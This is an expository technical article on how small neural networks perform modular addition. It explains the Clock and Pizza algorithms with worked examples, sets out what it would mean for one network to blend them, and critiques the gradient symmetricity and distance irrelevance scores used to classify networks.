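# Neural Networks That Blend Several Known Algorithms

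## Modular addition and the two named algorithms

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Small neural networks learn the operation fairly easily, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure produces its answers. The task is useful for this because it is small enough that a researcher can run a trained network on every possible input and compare a proposed explanation with all the outputs.

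Researchers have described two procedures for modular addition in detail and named them the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle; the Clock then adds angles, while the Pizza averages points. Some trained networks fit neither description cleanly, so a single network might be able to blend the two. Whether it can depends on details this summary leaves out, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

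### The task and the network

A network for this task takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must choose the correct answer c from the same range. The inputs are labels whose format doesn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network must learn any arithmetic structure during training.

The network first looks up an embedding for each label, a list of (typically) 128 numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, an attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors at different input positions, here those of a and b. The weights depend on a and b in ordinary learned attention but stay fixed in uniform attention, where the layer in effect adds the two embeddings.

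A layer of neurons comes next. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums of the neuron outputs then give p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. Training also favors a wide margin between the correct answer's logit and the others, because the training objective converts the logits into probabilities and penalizes any probability on wrong answers.

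Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and held out 20%. Both groups worked mainly with one-layer transformers that had four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and 512 neurons. Holding pairs back matters because a network can memorize the addition table. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did this at first, scoring perfectly on the training pairs and badly on the others, and generalized only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The algorithms below describe the networks at the end of training.

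After training, the embeddings of many such networks contain circles. When all p numbers are plotted in the right two dimensions, the number a sits at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where the angle step w equals 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. On an ordinary clock face, k = 1 and each hour is 30° past the last. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, with p = 59, had a circle with k = 17, so consecutive numbers sat 17/59 of a turn apart, about 104°, and neighbors on the circle were not consecutive numbers. By a strict test of roundness, only about 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings; others had lines or more tangled curves. The Clock and the Pizza explain the circular ones.

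### The Clock

The Clock adds the two angles. If a sits at angle wa and b at angle wb, the point at angle w(a+b) is the place on the circle where the answer belongs, and the wrap-around comes free because a full turn changes nothing. The difficulty is that the network holds coordinates and not angles. School trigonometry supplies the conversion:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

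To score a candidate c, the network compares this point with the position of c on the same circle, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding:

logit(c) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The scoring step needs only fixed weights, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate. The middle step is the hard part because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and adding embeddings can never produce such a product.

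Learned attention can. Let A be the weight that an attention head puts on a, so that b gets 1 − A, and let v(a) and v(b) be the vectors it averages. The output is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + (A − ½)(v(a) − v(b))

Nanda and colleagues found that A − ½ was close to a wave in a minus the same wave in b, at a single frequency. If it equals α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) and v contains a sine, multiplying out the second term gives −α sin(w(a+b)), which depends on the sum of the angles, plus terms that involve only a or only b. In their main network, two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two only enlarged the embeddings. That network used five frequencies, which implies that the ReLU layer supplied the products at the remaining three.

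A ReLU layer can do the multiplication the Clock needs, so the Clock does not strictly need attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network without attention answers correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron's input is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, at the same frequency but with independent random phases (starting angles). Averaged over the phases, the logits depend only on a+b−c, which is the Clock's formula.

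Nanda and colleagues called the procedure "Fourier multiplication". Later that year, Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock, using the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at ten. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that trained networks do not naturally arrive at the Clock in this form, which bears directly on whether there are two algorithms to blend.

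### The Pizza

The Pizza starts from the same circle and takes the midpoint of the two embedded points. No multiplication is necessary, and uniform attention is enough. Another pair of school identities shows where the midpoint lies:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on half the angle for a+b, which is useful for finding the answer, but its distance from the center varies with a−b, which is irrelevant to the answer.

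Halving an angle on a circle gives two possible directions, opposite each other. On a 12-hour face, for example, 1 + 11 and 5 + 7 both come to 12, which counts as 0, but the midpoint of 1 and 11 lies above the center, toward the 12, while the midpoint of 5 and 7 lies below it, toward the 6. Both midpoints are on the same line through the center, as are the midpoints of all other pairs with that sum. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc. Zhong and colleagues chose the name "Pizza" partly for these slices and partly because the computation happens inside the circle, where a pizza's toppings are, rather than on its rim.

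To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle, which sends both ends of a line to the same place. Absolute values do this approximately, thanks to the fact that

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. Now set t = w(a+b)/2 and call the midpoint's coordinates x and y. Then |x| − |y| comes out close to |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)). Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the calculation gives the matching sine. Scoring each candidate as the Clock does then yields

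logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor, the envelope, depends only on a−b and scales all the logits for a pair up or down together. The second factor is the Clock's logit.

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons would be enough for one circle. Trained networks use more; in one attention-free network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, a single circle used 44. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained in *Modular addition without black-boxes* what such a large group of neurons computes. Each neuron responds to the midpoint with its own phase φ, and its output weight for candidate c follows a cosine with phase 2φ. When the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral whose exact value is ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), before the envelope is applied. In their main network, the sum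 differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

There is also direct evidence that the network relies on the absolute-value part of ReLU, which can be written as ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ReLU in an already trained attention-free network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance level for their p = 23.

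In the random-phase network from the previous section, each neuron's cosine in a and its cosine in b had unrelated phases, so the envelope averaged out. When the network adds the embeddings before any neuron acts on them, the two cosines in each neuron must share a phase, so the envelope remains.

### Both algorithms by hand

On a 12-hour face with k = 1, each hour can be written as a pair of coordinates, the first for height toward the 12 and the second for distance toward the 3. The hours 2 and 5, an ordinary pair, sit at 60° and 150°, so their coordinates are (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5).

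The Clock's products give

- 0.5 × (−0.866) − 0.866 × 0.5 = −0.866
- 0.866 × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5

The point (−0.866, −0.5) is at 210°, the position of 7. The logit for 7 is 1, the logits for 6 and 8 are 0.866, and the logit for 1, directly opposite 7, is −1.

The Pizza's midpoint is (−0.183, 0.683), which lies 0.707 from the center in the direction 105°, half of 210°. The exact formula would give 7 a logit of 0.707 and its neighbors 0.612, which are the Clock's scores scaled down by the envelope. With actual absolute values, |x| − |y| is −0.5 and the rotated version is −0.259, which give logits of 0.562 for 7, 0.5 for 6 and 0.474 for 8. The approximation narrows 7's lead over 6, but 7 still has the highest logit.

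The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, at 30° and 210°. The Clock still adds them correctly. Its products come to (−0.5, −0.866), which is 240°, the position of 8, and 8 gets a logit of 1, as 7 did before. The Pizza's midpoint is (0, 0), so every absolute value and all twelve logits are zero, and the algorithm cannot identify the sum. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also (0, 0), though their sum is 10. All six opposite pairs share this midpoint but have different sums, so no later processing of that point can distinguish them.

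When p is odd, as in the experiments, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the envelope falls to about 0.027 for the worst pairs, compared with 1 when a = b, so a little noise elsewhere in the network is enough to make the answer wrong.

### Why networks use several frequencies

Trained networks almost never rely on only one circle. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and Yip and colleagues found three to five in most of the 151 uniform-attention networks they trained. The last layer adds the logits from all the circles.

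In both algorithms, one reason to use several frequencies is that a single cosine has a very blunt peak. With p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores about 0.9985, whatever the frequency. That gap is enough to pick the correct answer in exact arithmetic, but training rewards wide margins. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, while the wrong answers that score nearly 1 differ between frequencies, so adding the scores widens the margin. For example, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, and the sum is close to zero. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but adding frequency 52 lowers its total because its score there is well below zero.

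Using several circles also helps the Pizza algorithm because each circle has its own set of nearly opposite pairs. The network with the circle at frequency 17 had two other main circles, at frequencies 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the envelope is 0.027. The envelope is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the network can use those two circles for the pair.

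This remedy depends on p being odd. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other at every odd frequency, and the answers 8 and 2 fall on the same point at every even frequency. Extra copies of the Pizza therefore could not determine whether 1 + 7 is 8 or 2.

A different correction would help with opposite pairs, and Zhong and colleagues found traces of it. Each main circle in their network had a companion circle at twice the frequency. For 1 and 7, the doubled angles are 60° and 420°, which are the same point on the circle, so the midpoint is also that point, (0.5, 0.866), as far from the center as possible. Reversing its sign gives (−0.5, −0.866), the position of 8 on the original face. In general, the companion adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)), which raises the right answer's score for opposite pairs and lowers it for close ones. The correction mattered little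 in that network by the end of training, when removing it reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Yip and colleagues found a correction of the same form inside individual neurons. In roughly 84% of them, the second-strongest frequency was double the strongest.

The correction makes the Clock and Pizza algorithms harder to tell apart by their outputs. If the correction is half as strong as the main term, the combined envelope varies between 0.5 and 0.75, while the plain Pizza's varies between 0 and 1. The network's logits would then look much more like a Clock's, even though no part of the network adds angles.

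### What each algorithm predicts

The logits are one place to look for a difference between the two algorithms. At the correct answer, cos(w(a+b−c)) equals 1 for every pair, so a researcher can look for the envelope by checking whether that answer's logit changes with a−b.

The two algorithms also differ in their gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of the embedding changes. In the Clock's formula, a's coordinates multiply b's, so the gradient for a's embedding depends on b and the gradient for b's embedding depends on a. These gradients point at angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), respectively. For 2 and 5 with c = 7, the angles are 60° and 150°, so the gradients are perpendicular. In the Pizza, the logit depends on the two embeddings only through their sum, so a small change to either one has the same effect and the gradients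 are identical. They remain identical with the doubled-frequency correction because it also acts on a sum.

Zhong and colleagues turned these two contrasts into scores for whole networks. Distance irrelevance scores the logits, and gradient symmetricity scores the gradients. The predictions, however, hold for one frequency at a time, without the correction.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Operation on the two inputs | Multiplication | Addition, then absolute value |
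| Logit for candidate c | cos(w(a+b−c)) | ∣cos(w(a−b)/2)∣ cos(w(a+b−c)) |
| Correct answer's logit as a−b varies | Constant | Falls from 1 when a = b to near 0 for opposite pairs |
| Gradients for the two embeddings | Differ, by an angle of w(a−b) | Identical |

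## What it would mean for one network to blend them

Published papers use the claim that a network blends the Clock and the Pizza in more than one sense. Zhong and colleagues suggested that hybrids might exist, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) cites this as proof that both circuits can coexist in one network. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues with finding a class of algorithms that "mixes between these two". Running two circuits side by side differs from running one circuit of an intermediate type, and each claim needs different evidence.

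At least four claims need separating:

- In a frequency split, some of the network's circles feed a Clock and others feed a Pizza.
- In an intermediate envelope, a single frequency has logits that vary with a−b, but less than the Pizza's do.
- In a layer split, early layers perform one algorithm's characteristic operation and later layers perform the other's.
- In a switch during training, the network starts with one algorithm and ends with the other.

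### A general formula for the logits

The Clock and the Pizza produce logits of the same form, so one formula can cover both:

logit(c) = Σ A_k × E_k(a−b) × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The sum runs over the network's frequencies k. The amplitude A_k sets the weight of each frequency. The envelope E_k sets how that frequency's contribution changes with the difference between the inputs, and is scaled to equal 1 when a = b.

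Amplitudes vary in practice. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the strength of the wave in a+b ranged from about 42 at frequency 35 to about 67 at frequency 42. A fit with five amplitudes and constant envelopes explained 95% of the variation in that network's logits. Replacing the real logits with the fit lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula is still an approximation. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Clock network, the correct answer's logit changed with a+b, and the formula has no term for that.

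A simple envelope between the two algorithms is

E(a−b) = (1−λ) + λ|cos(w(a−b)/2)|

This is the Clock's constant envelope when λ = 0 and the Pizza's envelope when λ = 1. On the 12-hour face with λ = ½, the hours 2 and 5 have an envelope of 0.854, halfway between the Clock's 1 and the Pizza's 0.707. The opposite hours 1 and 7 have an envelope of 0.5, so the network can still compute their sum, 8.

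Each frequency can have its own λ. In a frequency split, some values are near 0 and others near 1, while an intermediate envelope has at least one value well away from both. But λ describes only the logits, and a Clock and a Pizza of equal strength, both at frequency 17, would produce the same logits as one mechanism with λ = ½. The formula also can't express a layer split, because it covers only the end of the computation.

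### A toy network with three frequencies

This example uses p = 59, the three main frequencies of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network (17, 3 and 44), and an amplitude of 1 for each frequency. The split version of the toy network uses the Pizza algorithm at frequency 17 and the Clock algorithm at the other two. The half-way version has λ = ½ at all three.

Both versions answer every pair correctly. Their envelopes are always positive and every wave peaks at the right answer, so accuracy cannot tell them apart. The correct answer's logit is just the sum of the three envelopes. Writing u for the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| at each frequency, the sums are

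split: 2 + u₁₇

half-way: 1.5 + ½(u₁₇ + u₃ + u₄₄)

| a−b | u₁₇ | u₃ | u₄₄ | Correct logit, split | Correct logit, half-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| 19 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 2.93 | 2.05 |

The two versions look similar overall. Both have their highest correct logit when a = b and their lowest when the inputs differ by 26. The standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs is 0.31 for the split version and 0.27 for the half-way version. For 13 of the 59 possible differences, or 22% of pairs, the two versions' correct logits are within 0.1 of each other.

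The gap between the two versions is ½(1 + u₁₇ − u₃ − u₄₄), so it is widest where u₁₇ differs most from both u₃ and u₄₄. Inputs that differ by 10 are close together on the circle for frequency 17 but nearly opposite on the other two circles. The split version loses almost nothing on these pairs, because its only Pizza works well there, while the half-way version loses nearly a third of its logit. Inputs that differ by 19 are nearly opposite only on the circle for frequency 17, and the split version has the lower logit on those pairs.

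A researcher who didn't know the frequencies' roles in advance would have trouble reading them off these totals. The logits of the wrong answers make it much easier. Multiplying every candidate's logit by the wave for one frequency and adding over all p candidates cancels the other frequencies, leaving

A_k × E_k(a−b) = (2/p) × Σ logit(c) × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

where the sum now runs over c. (This requires that no two of the frequencies are equal or add up to p, since those would give the same cosine.) For inputs that differ by 19, the calculation at frequency 17 gives 0.08 in the split version and 0.54 in the half-way version. For inputs that differ by 10, frequency 3 gives 1 in the split version and 0.51 in the half-way version. The two versions are easy to confuse only after the frequencies have been added together.

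### Copies and populations

A network with several Pizzas at different frequencies is still a Pizza network, not a blend, even though the Pizzas run in parallel and correct one another's errors. In the formula, λ is 1 at every frequency and only w changes. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of their Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. Keeping three raised this to 91.4% without a second algorithm. Likewise, a network with several Clocks at different frequencies is still a Clock network.

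A population of networks can also appear to blend algorithms when none of its members does. Suppose half the networks are pure Clocks and half are pure Pizzas, all at the same frequency. Their average envelope is ½ + ½|cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the half-way envelope. If a change in the architecture gradually raises the share of Clocks from zero to one, the average λ falls smoothly from 1 to 0, even though no network has an intermediate value.

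Something like this happens in language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small model, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and continued training them. When 10% of the training data came from a multiple-choice exam, one group of copies scored near 0% on the exam because they had not learned the answer format. The other group scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The average score of all 80 copies would describe neither group. With more than 20% exam data, all the copies scored around 25% or higher.

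The same caution applies to Zhong and colleagues' attention-rate sweep, which moved the architecture gradually from uniform to learned attention. Each point in their plots is a separately trained network, so a smooth trend across the points is compatible with blends but is not evidence for them until someone examines the individual networks in the middle of the sweep.

### What would confirm or refute each claim

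To confirm a frequency split, a researcher would need to find one trained network whose envelope stays near 1 at one frequency but, at another frequency, falls close to 0 when the inputs are nearly opposite. If every frequency has the same type of envelope, the network has no split, whatever its overall average.

A network can have a flat envelope without being a Clock, so a second check is needed. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a Pizza network with uniform attention. The Clock's formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza's only 86%. When they kept only the part of the logits that came from the absolute-value component of ReLU, the Clock's formula explained 85% and the Pizza's 99%. The doubled-frequency correction caused the discrepancy. Gradients can distinguish a Clock frequency from a Pizza frequency, because they differ between the two embeddings at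 a Clock frequency but not at a Pizza frequency, even one with the correction.

The correction can also make the Pizza's envelope resemble an intermediate one. If the correction is one-third as strong as the Pizza's main term, the combined envelope for opposite inputs is half its value for equal inputs, just as it is when λ = ½. But for inputs 120° apart on the circle, the corrected Pizza's envelope is the same as for equal inputs, while the λ = ½ envelope is 0.75 of its value for equal inputs. A plot of the measured envelope against |cos(w(a−b)/2)| would therefore be a straight line for the interpolated envelope and a curve for the corrected Pizza.

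A more direct test is to remove the doubled-frequency component from the neurons' inputs. If the ordinary Pizza envelope returns, the network was combining two Pizzas, not blending a Pizza with the Clock. If the envelope stays intermediate, the network may still be blending the two algorithms, and some other part of it must produce that envelope. Simple addition can't produce it, because any sum that treats a and b alike contains the midpoint's factor cos(w(a−b)/2). Learned attention, or neurons whose phases for a and b match only loosely, could weaken that factor.

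A layer split is harder to identify. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe something close to one in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They report "Pizza" neurons in the first layer, whose inputs are a wave in a plus a wave in b. They also report "Clock" interactions in later layers and in the logits, where waves in a+b appear. But waves in a+b are not enough to identify the Clock, because a pure Pizza also ends with them, without multiplication.

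Nor can a later multiplication undo an earlier average. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, then

x² − y² = cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b))

The envelope is now squared, but it is still zero for opposite inputs. To get the Clock's constant envelope, the later layer would need separate access to a and b, perhaps through a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past it unchanged. Confirming a layer split therefore requires finding the midpoint in an early layer and a product of a's and b's own coordinates in a later one. If the later layers use only the midpoint, the network still implements the Pizza algorithm, with more steps.

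A network could switch algorithms during training and still end up as a pure Clock. Zhong and colleagues saw signs of this in a network with ordinary learned attention, where a Pizza-like pattern in the logits appeared early and gradually faded. To test for a switch, a researcher would save copies of the network throughout training and calculate A and λ for each frequency in every copy. If λ falls from near 1 to near 0 at a frequency that stays in use, that frequency has changed algorithms. If one frequency's amplitude shrinks while another's grows and both keep their original λ, a Clock has replaced a Pizza, and the network had a frequency split while both were active. If λ never changes and no frequency replaces another, there was no switch.

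On a different task, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) fits a model's behavior at many training steps as a weighted combination of four named algorithms. The fits suggest that algorithms may occur together near the transitions. Weights fitted to behavior have the same limitation as λ. They measure how closely the outputs resemble each algorithm, and a mechanism outside the catalog could produce the same resemblance.

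## Scoring a whole network

Checking a network one frequency at a time is slow. Zhong and colleagues wanted to label large numbers of trained networks automatically, so they defined two scores, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Each reduces a network to one number and therefore loses information about individual frequencies.

### Gradient symmetricity

To calculate gradient symmetricity, a researcher chooses a set S of triples (a, b, c). For each triple, the researcher computes the gradient of c's logit with respect to a's embedding, g_a, and with respect to b's embedding, g_b. The score is the average cosine similarity of the two, meaning the cosine of the angle between them:

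gradient symmetricity = (1/|S|) × Σ (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| × |g_b|)

|S| is the number of triples, and the score can range from −1 to 1. With p = 59, there are 205,379 possible triples, of which Zhong and colleagues sampled 100 at random. Their reference networks scored 99.37% (Model A, with uniform attention) and 33.36% (Model B, with learned attention).

A pure Pizza scores 1 because its two gradients are identical. In a pure Clock, the gradients differ by an angle of w(a−b), and the cosine of that angle averages to zero over all pairs, so its formula gives a score of 0. Model B is supposed to be a typical Clock, yet it scores well above 0. Sampling doesn't explain the gap, because choosing 100 triples at random produces an error of only about 0.04 for a network with three equally strong Clocks.

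A frequency split would produce a score in this range. Each circle has its own two embedding dimensions, so the dot product of the full gradients is the sum of the circles' separate dot products. Suppose that all the circles are the same size and that a network runs one Pizza and n Clocks, all with the same amplitude. Averaging over every triple gives

gradient symmetricity = 1 − 4n / √((4n+1)(4n+4))

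This is 0.37 for one Clock and 0.23 for two. The split version of the three-frequency toy network has one Pizza and two Clocks, so it would score 0.23, which is lower than Model B's score.

But Model B does not necessarily contain a Pizza. The gradient depends on how the logit responds when an embedding moves slightly off its circle, and the Clock's formula for the logits does not determine that response. In the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found, the part of the attention output that supplies the products depends only on the difference between the two embeddings. On its own, that part would have exactly opposite gradients, giving a score of −1. The rest of the attention output depends on their sum and would score 1. A network with learned attention combines the two parts, so its score could be almost anything.

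Scores close to 1 are easier to interpret. Adding a Clock to a single Pizza, at one-tenth of the Pizza's amplitude, lowers the score from 1 to 0.98. A network that scores above 0.98 could therefore contain at most a very weak Clock.

### Distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance uses only the correct answer's logit, written L here. A researcher groups the pairs by their difference d = a−b, finds the standard deviation of L within each group, and averages over the p groups. Dividing by the standard deviation over all pairs gives the score:

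distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation of L when a−b = d) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

If L depends only on a−b, it is constant within each group and the score is 0. If L is unrelated to a−b, it varies about as much within each group as across the whole set, and the score is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

The difference between the inputs, a−b, can account for at most 1 − score² of the variance in L. This limit is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B, the reference Clock, so the difference may still matter a fair amount in the Clock.

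Zhong and colleagues use two different cut-offs between Pizza and Clock. When defining the score, they give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock (an earlier version of the paper put the cut-off at 0.5). But when they fitted a boundary between the two algorithms in their main experiment, they counted scores below 0.6 as Pizza, so a network that scores 0.5 is a Clock under the 0.4 cut-off but a Pizza under the 0.6 one.

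### Why a middling score is not a mixing proportion

It is tempting to read a distance irrelevance of 0.5 as "half Clock, half Pizza". A simple model shows why this is wrong. Suppose that a network has one Pizza of amplitude A and any number of Clocks whose amplitudes add up to C. Its correct logit is

L = C + A × |cos(w(a−b)/2)| + residual

The residual is the variation that the two formulas don't capture, and it isn't necessarily random. In Zhong and colleagues' Clock network, for instance, the correct logit from a single circle rose and fell with a+b. We assume the residual is unrelated to a−b and has standard deviation σ.

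Over all pairs, the Pizza's envelope has an average of 2/π and an average square of ½, so its variance is ½ − (2/π)², or about 0.095. The constant C contributes nothing to any standard deviation. The score is therefore approximately

distance irrelevance ≈ σ / √(σ² + 0.095A²)

With σ = 0.1, a Pizza of amplitude 1 gives a score of 0.31 and a Pizza of amplitude 0.2 gives 0.85, whether C is zero or a hundred. The score depends on the ratio of the Pizza's amplitude to the residual, not on the Clock's share of the logits. The 0.4 cut-off corresponds to a Pizza 7.4 times as strong as the residual, and the 0.6 cut-off to one 4.3 times as strong.

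An ideal Clock has A = 0 and σ = 0, so its score is 0/0, or undefined. Real Clocks get high scores only because they are imperfect. If there were no residual, a network whose logits were 99% Clock and 1% Pizza would score 0, the same as a perfect Pizza.

The residual might, however, grow with the Clock's amplitude, for example if each circle's errors are proportional to its strength. The score would then rise with the Clock's share, but converting the score to a share would still require knowing the size of those errors, which the score does not provide.

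The three-frequency toy network illustrates the problem. The table gives both scores for four versions of it, with a small residual and a larger one. For the half-way version, the gradient score assumes that a Clock and a Pizza of equal strength share each circle. The gradient calculation excludes the residual.

| Version | Distance irrelevance, σ = 0.1 | Distance irrelevance, σ = 0.3 | Gradient symmetricity |
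|---|---|---|---|
| Three Pizzas | 0.18 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Split: one Pizza, two Clocks | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Half-way at all three | 0.35 | 0.74 | about 0.6 |
| Three Clocks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

With the small residual, both blends count as Pizzas under either cut-off. With the larger residual, both count as Clocks, and the pure Pizza falls between the two cut-offs. The scores also put the blends in the wrong order. The half-way version scores as more Clock-like, even though it gets half of its amplitude from Pizzas and the split version gets only a third. The half-way version's three weaker envelopes dip at different values of a−b, so they partly even each other out.

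A pure Pizza can also score like a Clock if it has the doubled-frequency correction. A correction half as strong as the main term cuts the envelope's variance from 0.095 to 0.0075, which raises the score from 0.31 to 0.76 when σ = 0.1.

Zhong and colleagues saw related behavior in networks without attention. One design added the two embeddings and passed the sum through a single layer of ReLU neurons. Its logits depend only on the sum, so their gradients with respect to the two embeddings must be identical. Its distance irrelevance was generally higher than that of two similar designs with an extra linear layer. None of these networks could contain a Clock that gives the inputs different gradients, so something else must have caused the variation in their scores.

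### Reading the two scores together

When the two scores disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as grounds for ruling out a Clock. The second test works for the corrected Pizza because its gradients remain identical however flat its envelope becomes.

The rule works less well for blends. A split network with a strong Pizza and a small residual has low distance irrelevance, which suggests a Pizza, and low gradient symmetricity, which suggests a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other for all of their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1. This is decent evidence that such splits are rare in those experiments.

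Some of the Clocks could be splits with a larger residual. The split toy network would match Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 if its residual were about 0.5, a sixth of the correct logit's maximum of 3. That residual is large for a network with perfect accuracy, but neither score can rule it out.

### The attention-rate sweep

Zhong and colleagues used the scores to study which networks learn which algorithm. To set the attention rate r, which runs from 0 for uniform attention to 1 for learned attention, they replaced each head's table of learned attention weights, M, with

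r × M + (1 − r) × J

where J is a table of ones. If a head's learned weights are m for a and 1 − m for b, its output becomes

(1 − r/2)(v(a) + v(b)) + r(m − ½)(v(a) − v(b))

Only the second term can multiply. At r = ½ it is half as strong as with full attention, while the first term is one and a half times as strong, so the ratio of the second to the first falls to a third of its full-attention value. A network can partly compensate by making m more extreme. An attention rate of one-half is therefore not obviously the midpoint between the two architectures, and there is no reason to expect a half-and-half network there.

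The main experiments came in three sets:

- one-layer transformers with a width of 128 (the length of each embedding) and random attention rates
- one-layer transformers with random attention rates and random widths from 32 to 512
- transformers with two to four layers, a width of 128 and random attention rates

Every run lasted 20,000 passes through the training data. Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority of runs that had not reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs by then, so every network in the plots solves the task.

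Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, Pizzas dominated at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones. In wider networks, Clocks became dominant only at higher attention rates. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number however long the vectors are.

They describe the boundary between the two regions as almost linear in attention rate and width. The lines in their plots come from logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, which they applied once with gradient symmetricity above 98% as the criterion and once with distance irrelevance below 0.6. The lines separate the points fairly well and slope toward higher attention rates as width grows. Their straightness is not a finding, because logistic regression on two variables always draws a straight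 line.

Most of the circular networks had either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, but some fell in between. The paper's introduction refers to "sharp" transitions, while a later passage calls the change continuous and takes this as a hint that hybrid networks exist. The scores of the in-between networks can't show whether they are hybrids, because a noisy Pizza, a corrected Pizza and a true blend can all have middling distance irrelevance.

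Both algorithms and the transition between them still appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function called GeLU, added an equals sign to the input, or gave the two inputs separate embeddings. With separate embeddings, one Pizza network's two sets of circles did not line up exactly, so its correct logit peaked at pairs such as 6 and 3 instead of at equal inputs. Distance irrelevance still works with such a shift because it groups pairs by their difference, regardless of which difference gives the highest correct logit.

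The slope of the boundary also suggested that wider networks need more attention to become Clocks, so a wide enough network might learn the Pizza even with full attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training transformers with a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1. After several tries, they got one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Both scores are slightly more Pizza-like than Model A's. Learned attention makes the Clock possible but does not force a network to use it, so a network's architecture does not reliably show which algorithm it has learned.

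### Networks without circles

The plots of the sweep leave out most of the networks. By Zhong and colleagues' standard, 34.31% of the one-layer transformers were circular, as were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers.

The circularity test uses the embeddings' first four principal components, the four directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each of the p numbers has a position along each direction, and the test measures what share of the variation in those positions belongs to a single frequency. Circularity is the average of the four shares. A network had to reach 99.5% to count as circular, and Models A and B both scored around 99.8%.

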